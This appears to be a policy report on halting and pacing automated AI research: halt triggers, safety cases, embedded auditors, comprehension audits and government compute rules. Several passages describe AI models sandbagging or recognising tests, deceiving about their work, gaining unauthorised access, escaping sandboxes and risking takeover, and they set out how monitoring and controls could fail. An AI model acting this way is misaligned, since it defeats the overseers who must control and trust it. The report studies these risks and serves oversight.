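Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, since a promise that a company will break under pressure protects nobody. But the new condition is a poor trigger for a halt. To judge its lead, Anthropic has to guess what its rivals have developed but not yet released. The condition also lapses when the race is close, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

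In late September 2026, Anthropic seemed to have a lead. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, suggested that it could hold back new top models until the end of the year unless a rival caught up. According to TechCrunch, Anthropic later delayed pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incidents. So the company will sometimes slow down without being obliged to, but outsiders cannot predict when.

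### Choosing a trigger

A trigger can fire when nothing is wrong, or fire too late. It can also give people a reason to manipulate whatever it measures.

A developer can run capability tests before a model does any harm. But high scores that don't carry over to real research would cause false alarms. The alarm would also come late if a model deliberately underperformed or if the developer improved it with better tools after the test. Alaga and Schuett want a high threshold because pausing is so disruptive, but they also want very few dangerous models to slip through, which is harder to achieve with a higher threshold.

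OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, proposes shared limits on how capable models may become. The company would base them partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity changes smoothly as models improve, which makes it harder to overshoot a threshold by accident.

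But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that the values are hard to compare across companies and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much better at research without crossing the limit. OpenAI has published its models' scores over time, but it calculated them on internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

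The share of research that AI carries out is closer to the concern. It could still cause a false alarm if a shortage of compute held back progress, and it could rise too quickly for occasional reviews to catch. The share of research that Claude "leads" rose so fast in 2026 that a board checking twice a year could have seen it near zero at one meeting and at a quarter at the next. Companies also decide how to classify their own work. According to Bodkin and colleagues, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a value of its automation metrics that would trigger limits.

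A trigger based on the rate of progress would measure acceleration directly, but the measurements are too imprecise for a sharp threshold. If the agreed limit were a doubling, METR's range for Anthropic, from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, would include values below and above it, so it wouldn't settle whether to halt. Establishing a rate also requires data from several models, and a burst of spending on compute could raise the rate without any automation. A company close to the limit might delay finishing a model or choose benchmarks that showed slower progress.

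Incidents leave less room for argument about whether something went wrong, but if only successful breaches count, a halt will always come after a breach. The first note on the agents' message board appeared two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and it would not have set off a trigger that required a break-in. thezvi would count any attempt, even one that the safeguards blocked. That would give much earlier warning but also many more alarms, including some from agents that were just confused by a broken tool.

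The bigger danger with incident triggers is that they reward companies for not looking for incidents. Anthropic found its three cases of unauthorised access because it searched old records. If each discovery had automatically stopped training for a month, its staff would have had a strong reason to search less thoroughly. A rule could reduce this problem by imposing a longer halt for incidents that a company should have found but did not.

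A failed audit can reveal a weakness before it causes an incident. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which auditors pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who may not use AI during the meeting. They must thoroughly understand the design and how the code behaves, and be familiar with the main findings. They do not have to explain why the model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can fully do that. One failure halts only the affected part of the work. After repeated failures, the team loses its authority to release anything, and the company must roll back the affected releases.

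A sound project could fail an audit because its team explained it badly, which is one reason to allow appeals. An audit can also catch a problem too late, because auditors sample only some of the work. If they examined a random 10% of contributions, they would have a 90% chance of missing any one that was badly understood. If 20 were badly understood, the chance of missing them all would be about 12%, so the method is much better at finding a widespread loss of understanding than a single mistake. Teams could cheat by memorising explanations written by an AI, although good follow-up questions should make that difficult. Even a team that understands its work perfectly may be building something dangerous.

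Many researchers doubt that any of these triggers would capture the real risk. Field, Douglas and Krueger surveyed 25 AI researchers in 2026, and Bodkin and colleagues report that 14 of them ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk from AI. Participants were sceptical that anyone could define effective red lines for it. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the abstract danger of an intelligence explosion.

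This is a good argument against relying on one number, but a trigger can be useful without defining the danger, as long as a false alarm causes little disruption. It seems best to match the response to the strength of the signal. For example, the company could be required to hold a review within a week if the share of automated research jumps, and to stop the class of training involved at once if an agent escapes its sandbox. Two weak signals together, such as rapid progress and failed audits, could also justify a halt that neither would justify alone.

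### What a company should have to show before it restarts

Reasonable suspicion should be enough to order a halt, but the people who want to resume work should have to explain why it is safe. They could do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for AI, mainly to cover internal deployment. Anthropic wrote in the same year that a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages and would ideally give an upper limit for the probability of catastrophe.

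*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments that a system is acceptably safe "in a given context". The context matters for a restart because a case for training a model offline, for example, would not cover the same model with a live internet connection.

On 28 September 2026, during its second pause, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a long-term aim, partly because new abilities bring new and complex behaviour. OpenAI resumed training three days later, so it probably did not base that decision on a full safety case.

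The first part of the argument, on alignment training, should show that the run will not teach the model to misbehave. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* explains that both people and AI agents should check the training data, and that graders should penalise attempts to cheat. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI and Anthropic had both accidentally exposed to them. The developer should also track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which the run must stop.

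The case must then show that a model that misbehaved anyway could not escape. Developers should use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack the sandboxes and surrounding systems, after analysing whether that is safe. They should test every service the model could touch, including stored copies of web pages. This is a demanding standard because the attacking model is about as capable as the one the barriers are meant to contain.

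Finally, the case has to show that someone would notice a problem in time. The guidelines call for live monitoring that misses very few harmful actions, and urgent alerts that page a person and automatically pause the run. Transcripts should go into storage that nobody can later edit, so neither an agent nor a careless employee can destroy the evidence.

The arguments from evaluations and from monitoring could both fail for the same reason. A model that recognises tests could seem well aligned in evaluations and also behave well whenever it suspects that a monitor is watching. Both arguments would then rest on the false assumption that the model behaves the same way when it thinks it is unobserved.

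*Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that developers can safely continue only if they can confidently make four claims: training did not reward the model for undermining its developers, strong tests found no tendency to do so, the model never tried it during internal use, and monitors would detect any reasoning about it. This standard is stricter on one point, because a single confirmed attempt would defeat the third claim, even if the attempt failed.

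There may not yet be enough evidence to support claims that work can safely resume. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report good results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Even a long, carefully organised safety case could therefore rest on weak evidence. Companies could partly guard against this by writing down, before testing, which results would keep the halt in place.

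OpenAI's guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning, so they don't cover the company's internal use of finished models, which its September halt also stopped. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers internal use separately and relies on alignment tests and close monitoring.

### Who has the authority to halt

In an emergency, the people on duty must have the authority to act, as they do under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for urgent alerts. Decisions about whole runs go to more senior staff. The guidelines list approvals from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and they allow for dissent through pre-mortems, in which staff imagine that the run has gone badly and explain why.

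If a run needs several approvals, one worried executive could block it, provided each approver is really able to refuse. But all three approvers work for the company that wants the model, and the research lead may have spent months preparing the run. thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to refuse is not limited to one level of management. At Anthropic, high-risk cases have gone to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. Google DeepMind sends its response plans to internal safety councils.

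Commercial pressure can weaken this authority without anyone formally overruling it. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and it did not know whether other companies were applying comparable standards. A head of safety who asks to extend a pause by a week has to weigh a visible competitive setback against a harm that may never happen.

The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was an easier test, because OpenAI had a commercial reason to withhold a model that misleads its customers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. Chief executive Sam Altman presented the cancellation as a normal business decision, since the model would not have been good for users. It would be harder to stop a model that customers loved and only the safety team distrusted.

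David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and argued that new rules would not be enough without a change in culture. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi agrees, reasoning that people determined to get around a rule will usually manage it. Culture is hard to measure, but some signs are visible, such as whether staff who stop a run over a false alarm are thanked or blamed.

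Companies can also plan ahead to make halts less disruptive. Alaga and Schuett recommend building possible pauses into research plans, deciding in advance which other projects would use the idle compute, and not promising release dates. Ordering a halt would then not mean breaking a promise to customers or leaving thousands of chips idle.

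## What can independent auditors check inside an AI company?

AI companies mostly decide for themselves when to halt and when to resume. An independent auditor could check those decisions, but only with access to records, models and staff that outsiders do not normally have.

### What an auditor needs to see

To confirm that OpenAI shut down the research models behind the Hugging Face attack, an auditor would need the log of every job run on its clusters, a list of the models' saved versions (OpenAI's staff at first overlooked one), and private conversations with the engineers who carried out the shutdown.

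*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving auditors access that could include model internals, the training process, compute allocation, records of executive decisions and staff interviews, depending on what the audit covers. It recommends auditing the whole company because a model can do harm before it is released. To protect trade secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Chan and colleagues also propose that companies report how they decide whether to expand internal use of a research system.

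Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that outside testers often get limited access to a model, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define "appropriate".

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors spend at least several months assessing the company as a whole, see more non-public information and take less on trust. At AAL-3, they rely on fewer assumptions, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company. The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers. AAL-3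 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, so no auditor can currently prove that a company isn't secretly running a model it claims to have stopped.

Even a sound audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and software. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each report to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and they want the findings to lapse when those conditions change. Otherwise, a company could keep citing a favorable report on a system it had since replaced.

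### What four companies showed METR

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information on what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly AI was progressing. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to stop.

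The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, and each could redact or anonymise what it had shared. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers learn something about the industry but very little about which company manages the risk worst.

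METR has separately reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks from automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of the evidence behind its review of the February 2026 account: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Because all of this came from Anthropic, it would have helped METR much more in judging whether the company's argument was coherent than in checking whether the underlying facts were right.

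Testing a system directly gives stronger evidence than a written questionnaire. In March 2026, METR published the results of an exercise in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, which a questionnaire would probably not have revealed.

### Embedded auditors at Anthropic and OpenAI

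In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded auditors, independent examiners who work inside a company with lasting access to its staff, records and systems. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets.

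Anthropic announced in September that it was arranging for Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to evaluate its models. On 15 October it announced a closer arrangement with METR. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these publicly without revealing the redacted information. Faculty and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, work under more restrictive terms.

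OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models.

| Auditor and host | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to model architecture, customer data or legally privileged information |
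| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Early stage, with less access than METR |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
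| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce has narrower access at OpenAI than METR has at Anthropic. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site from early December, with access to a handful of models, selected tests and a large number of old transcripts. Transluce calls this "not comparable" to an employee's access. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they may see anything more, but Transluce can publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

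The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a serious gap for anyone concerned with automated research, because companies use their newest models internally first. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, but the public will have to trust the committee to act on them.

Auditors at OpenAI also face limits on what they can report from conversations with staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer described a warning that managers had ignored, and no record of it existed, the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

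Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. He seems clearly right about access. Even so, the new terms are more open than those of the pilot review that METR and Redwood carried out at OpenAI in July and August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI had someone accompany the two researchers on site and received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, whereas Apollo and Transluce can at least explain how redactions affected their conclusions.

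### Inspectors at nuclear plants and banks

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations resident inspectors at operating commercial nuclear plants, and its rules entitle them to immediate access equivalent to that of regular employees. On paper, Anthropic has given METR similar access.

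The comparison fails because AI auditors lack the powers of a plant's regulator. A plant's operator cannot choose its inspectors or send them away, and the Commission can order the plant to shut down. Anthropic chose METR, which can publish criticism but cannot stop a training run. The White House accord of September 2026, which calls for outside auditors, is also voluntary.

The comparison with bank examiners also fails on scale. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice. He expects six people to spend most of their capacity just keeping up with Anthropic's documents.

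Nuclear inspectors can also compare a plant with an approved design based on well-understood physics, but AI auditors have no equivalent. Even US bank regulators, who have detailed guidance on how banks should manage their models, left generative and agentic AI out of the 2026 revision because the technology is new and changing quickly.

METR can publish its findings, which is an advantage over bank examiners, whose findings are usually confidential. Examiners who have legal power may also fail to use it in time. Silicon Valley Bank still had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in 2023. An AI company that finishes a new model every few weeks could change much more than a bank while its auditors wait for a reply.

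### Work that nobody has read

An auditor could find every record in order and still miss that nobody at the company understands the work. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon wrote that staff had little choice but to have one copy of Astra read another's output, although people had still been reading the code one or one and a half generations earlier. In July 2026, Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool, said Anthropic was at a stage of AI adoption where people step in only for exceptions, and was moving towards one where Claude starts most of the agents itself.

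Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of this in open-source AI projects, whose code and reviews anyone can read. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI agents were in common use, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. The data cover 224 organisations and 54,000 to 162,000 accepted code changes per quarter.

A second person formally reviewed about 80% of changes in which the researchers detected no use of AI, and this share stayed steady. The share was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes made with AI, but this gap disappears when each contributor counts equally. For 42 accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of changes, the share fell from about 50% to below 30%. Among projects active throughout the period, the share for these accounts fell less, to about 40%.

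Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had dropped to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46% for the rest. Regular contributors were submitting 2.83 times as much code, so the rate would have fallen to about 35% even if reviewers had written as many comments as before. The drop is therefore consistent with reviewers working as hard as they used to but being unable to keep up, and does not show that they have stopped caring.

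Comments are an imperfect measure of understanding, since a reviewer can understand a change and have nothing to add. Open-source projects also differ from frontier companies, which probably have more AI-written code and may have better reviewers.

Shen and Tamkin found more direct evidence in experiments where using AI impaired developers' understanding of an unfamiliar programming library. They concluded that AI-enhanced productivity is "not a shortcut to competence". If this carries over to frontier research, a team could use AI to produce working code with an unfamiliar tool and be unable to find the fault when the code breaks.

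### How a comprehension audit would work

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which would test understanding directly. The process has six stages. In the first, onboarding, the auditors learn the company's systems and methods much as a new engineer would. They then monitor code changes, experiments and upcoming releases, and watch for warning signs such as staff spending less time inspecting what agents produce.

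In the selection stage, auditors pick contributions to audit within a fixed budget. They may choose some for their importance or because of warning signs, but they should pick others at random. They prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice.

The audit resembles the oral examination of a doctoral thesis and might last up to 90 minutes. Contributors may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions, and they must say if they learned something only after finishing the contribution.

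The team must understand the contribution's design, code and process deeply, and be familiar with its findings and the analysis of results. For the inner workings of a model, the industry's usual limited understanding is enough. The knowledge can be spread across the team, as long as someone can answer each important question.

Suppose AI agents wrote a filter that removes low-quality pages from training data. The team can explain why it wanted the filter and how its parts fit together. But when an auditor asks whether a page that the filter fails to process still goes into the training data, nobody knows. If the filter is central to the contribution, this gap could be enough to fail the audit, even if the filter works perfectly.

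A team passes if it has an acceptable understanding of everything the auditors examined. It passes conditionally, with a deadline for filling the gaps, if they are in less critical areas or arose because a colleague left. It fails if there is a significant gap in an important area. If the meeting is late, the contribution is on hold until the meeting takes place, with the same restrictions as a failure, so a team gains nothing by postponing.

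In the response stage, after a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including for internal use. In the example, it could not use a model trained on the filtered data as a research agent until the auditors had verified that the team now understood the filter. The team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. Repeated failures, or failures in critical systems, remove the whole unit's release authority and trigger a rollback.

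In the last stage, called strategic updates, the review board looks for trends across audits and checks that different auditors grade consistently. The company uses the results to change how it does research, and ideally publishes a summary.

### How many audits would be enough

Auditors cannot question people about everything, so they have to rely on a sample. Let f be the fraction of contributions that would fail an audit. One randomly chosen contribution passes with probability 1 − f, and n of them all pass with probability (1 − f)^n. The probability P of finding at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − f)^n. Solving for n gives:

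n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

If a quarter of contributions would fail and the auditors want a 99% chance of finding at least one, n is ln(0.01) / ln(0.75), or 16.01. Sixteen audits fall just short, so they need 17, which matches the paper's figure. The formula also gives the paper's other figures. The last row of the table applies it to a rarer problem.

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
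|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

At the lower rates, random sampling takes too many audits to be practical, so auditors have to use the warning signs to decide where to look.

The calculation assumes that auditors choose contributions at random and that the results are independent. The results are not independent if auditors save time by checking several contributions from each team. Suppose one team in four understands none of its work and the other teams understand all of theirs. Auditing one contribution from each of 17 randomly chosen teams would have a 99% chance of finding a failure, but auditing 17 contributions from only four randomly chosen teams would have a 68% chance.

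Auditors also can't infer much from a single failure about how common the problem is. If only 5% of contributions would fail, 17 audits would still have a 58% chance of including at least one failure. Bodkin and colleagues treat a first failure as a reason to look more closely, which seems right.

### Coaching, secrecy and capture

The formula also assumes that auditors always recognise a failure. If coaching helped 40% of the failing teams pass, the effective failure rate would drop from 25% to 15%, and the auditors would need 29 audits instead of 17. Short notice makes coaching harder, and so does checking the answers against records from when the team approved its work. The proposal also forbids companies to punish staff for a poor result, which reduces the incentive to cheat, but managers would still badly want a pass if a failure could delay a major model.

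Cost is a weaker objection. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two auditors about three months, or 1,000 hours in total. Company staff would spend about 150 hours, not counting onboarding and setting up access. Finding qualified auditors would be much harder than paying for them. If a company wanted 17 audits a quarter in each of ten departments, it would need about 14 full-time auditors at the pilot's pace, more than twice as many people as METR has inside Anthropic for all its work there.

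Companies have reason to keep secrets from auditors, who could take valuable methods to a competitor or have them stolen. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But secrecy can defeat the purpose of an audit. Anthropic keeps model architecture from METR, so METR could not properly question a team whose contribution was a new architecture.

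An auditor may also become too close to the company. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it accepts free access to models and needs the companies to keep letting it in. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and a public body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Taking the choice of auditor away from the company would probably help most, since an auditor could then fail a team without risking its next contract.

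No frontier company has yet tried comprehension audits. In the proposed pilot, two auditors would grade each team separately, and the pilot would count as a success if they agreed at least 90% of the time, though they could agree and both be wrong. The paper also acknowledges that if a pilot found no gaps, the staff might understand their work very well or the audits might be unable to detect ignorance. One way to tell the difference would be to also test a few engineers who had never worked on the contribution being audited and had only a day to study it. If they passed too, the audit would not be measuring the understanding it is meant to protect.

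## How could a government slow or redirect automated AI research?

Anthropic can halt only its own training runs, but a government can impose rules on every frontier company in its territory at once. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to.

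### From an open letter to a speed limit

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They argued that no single company or country could slow development alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, and they did not call for a stop or a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reads the letter as a request to prepare for later coordination rather than to change the pace now.

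The letter is short, and Fortune (2026) describes its language as careful and slightly vague. IFP points out that the letter gives no specific evidence that full automation is close or dangerous, and that many different policies would satisfy it. People with different views can easily sign such a broad request, but a government would have to decide what to limit and by how much before turning it into a rule.

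*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes three steps. Frontier companies would admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

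Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models then could barely act as agents and gave safety researchers little to study. He now believes an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies use the time for safety research. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that, because laws take time to pass, he also wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime.

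Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines a law for frontier companies. They would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. Companies could not use a much more capable model to help build its successors during its first 60 to 90 days, except through safety work. Regulators would also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers such thresholds to caps on compute, but Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he proposes no values for the thresholds.

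thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports these requirements but doubts that they would restrain a company determined to get around them. He points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it treats as its real policy.

### Stopping training while customers keep their service

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, worked out some of the missing details in *How to pace the US frontier*. The paper presents four options, which the group drafted in about a week and calls tentative. The group would start with a simple rule and move to more demanding ones as the government became able to enforce them.

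The simplest option is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including internal ones. A government could enforce it by requiring each company to use all its compute to serve outside customers. Companies would still earn money from their existing models but would have no compute left to train new ones. AI Futures believes the US government could do this today with very little preparation.

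A company that saw the ban coming could generate a large stock of training data to use afterwards. During the ban, its engineers could also find ways to run existing models more cheaply. AI Futures acknowledges both problems but replies that the company still could not do any frontier training during the ban. However, the stored data could produce a burst of progress once training resumed, so lifting the ban without replacing it with another limit would be risky. The ban would also stop any safety research that needs the company's compute. AI Futures therefore treats it as a stopgap.

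### Dividing a company's compute

The second option sets minimum shares of compute for certain uses. For example, a company might have to use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. It could use the remaining 5% to improve its models.

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and now uses 40 for customers and 60 to make its models more capable. Under the rule, 70 units go to customers, 25 to safety research and 5 to capabilities, so the compute for capabilities falls to a twelfth of what it was.

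But safety research can also make models more capable. A better way of finding errors in a model's reasoning, for example, could help train a stronger model. AI Futures assumes that the 25 units of safety research would advance capabilities as much as 5 extra units of capabilities research. The company would have the equivalent of 10 units of capabilities research, twice what the rule appears to allow.

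| Share of safety compute that also advances capabilities | Equivalent capabilities compute | Compared with the original 60 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 units | 8% |
| 20% (AI Futures' assumption) | 10 units | 17% |
| 50% | 17.5 units | 29% |
| 100% | 30 units | 50% |

Progress would probably slow by less than these percentages suggest, because researchers would drop their least promising experiments first. If the speed of progress were proportional to the square root of compute, the company would advance at 29% of its old speed with 5 units and 41% with 10. The limit would also loosen as the company bought more chips. If its total compute grew sixfold, the 10 units would become 60, the amount it had before the limit.

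The last row of the table represents a company that relabels all its safety compute and uses it for capabilities research. A regulator would struggle to prevent this by judging each project, since much research serves both safety and capabilities, and the company knows far more about it than the regulator does. AI Futures instead relies on publication, because a company that did capabilities research with its safety compute would pay for the research alone but share the results with its competitors.

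Publishing the research could also make it less relevant to the newest models, because researchers may avoid using their company's best methods in work that everyone will read. AI Futures suggests starting with a safety minimum of about 5% and letting companies withhold code that reveals a model's architecture. The government would raise the minimum towards 25% once the research seemed to be improving safety without adding too much to capabilities.

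Serving customers could also become a loophole. A company might let another firm use its model to generate training data and then buy the data back. AI Futures would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on customers' data. Auditors with extensive internal access would check how the company used its compute.

A more basic objection is that fixed shares slow research at the wrong time. AI Futures ran the 70% and 25% minimums through its forecasting model, assuming they took effect once AI had fully automated software engineering. It concludes that fixed shares give society much more time during an intelligence explosion, but mostly while the models are still relatively weak. Extra time would be more valuable later, when mistakes are more dangerous and the models can help more with safety research.

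A government could respond by raising the minimums as models improved, which is partly why AI Futures wants it to test companies' internal models. Companies might train their models to do badly on these tests, but auditors could check the training records for signs of this, or give a model extra training on research tasks to see what it can really do.

### Keeping the newest models out of AI research

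The third option limits which models can work as research agents. For this work, companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, though they could sell newer ones to customers immediately. The public might then use a model months before it helped build its successors, which would reverse the usual order. The rule would also delay when a model capable of sabotaging AI research could do so.

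Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic has recently produced about one new internal model every six weeks, so after the wait each model could still spend about a month helping to build the next one.

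Burtsev's model of self-improvement gives a rough idea of how much the length of the wait matters, if we assume that a wait only makes each development cycle longer. In the earlier example, the effect of an improvement grows by half in each four-month cycle.

| Wait before a model can do AI research | Length of a cycle | Growth of the effect over 28 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 17 times |
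| 14 days (Anthropic's current rule) | About 4.5 months | 13 times |
| 90 days (Amodei's upper figure) | About 7 months | 5 times |
| 9 months (AI Futures' suggestion) | 13 months | 2.4 times |

The table probably exaggerates the benefit, because people and older models would keep making progress during the wait. Still, it suggests that Anthropic's current rule would do little to prevent acceleration, while a 90-day wait could do a great deal.

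In AI Futures' model, progress under the nine-month rule is faster than under minimum shares of compute while AI systems are weak, and slower once they are strong. The rule also has the largest effect where AI speeds up research the most. That could make it acceptable to people who doubt that self-improvement will accelerate, since they would expect the rule to have little effect on companies.

Enforcement would be harder than for a simple ban. Auditors would have to decide, for example, whether an engineer is doing AI research when using the newest model to repair software that serves both customers and training runs. AI Futures would like to exempt safety research, testing and monitoring, but would give up these exemptions if companies abused them.

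### A ceiling on risk

These three rules reduce risk by limiting the pace of research. AI Futures' fourth option limits the risk directly, and the group considers it the best if governments can make it work. Several independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the probability that a company's work over a coming period would cause an existential catastrophe, such as a permanent AI takeover. A weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below a limit, for example 1% a month.

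The 1% figure comes from an illustrative calculation for the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Suppose this period would last 18 months at full speed, with a 75% risk of an irreversible takeover, and that regulation could reduce the risk to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month for 17 months, the chance of avoiding a takeover is 0.99^51, or about 60%, which leaves a risk of about 40%.

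However, slowing down would lengthen the period. If it lasted 30 months, the same 1% a month would add up to a risk of about 60%. The government would therefore need a stricter monthly limit for a longer period, or it could limit the total risk instead.

Even 1% is very high by the standards of other industries. The US aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour. A 1% risk spread evenly over a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the outcome would be far worse than a plane crash. AI Futures nevertheless thinks companies might find it extremely difficult to stay below 1%.

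A limit on risk would reward precautions that the other rules don't. A company that caught a model trying to pass its own goals to its successor could reduce its assessed risk by withdrawing the model from use. Companies would also have a reason to agree on safer training methods, even ones that needed ten times as much compute.

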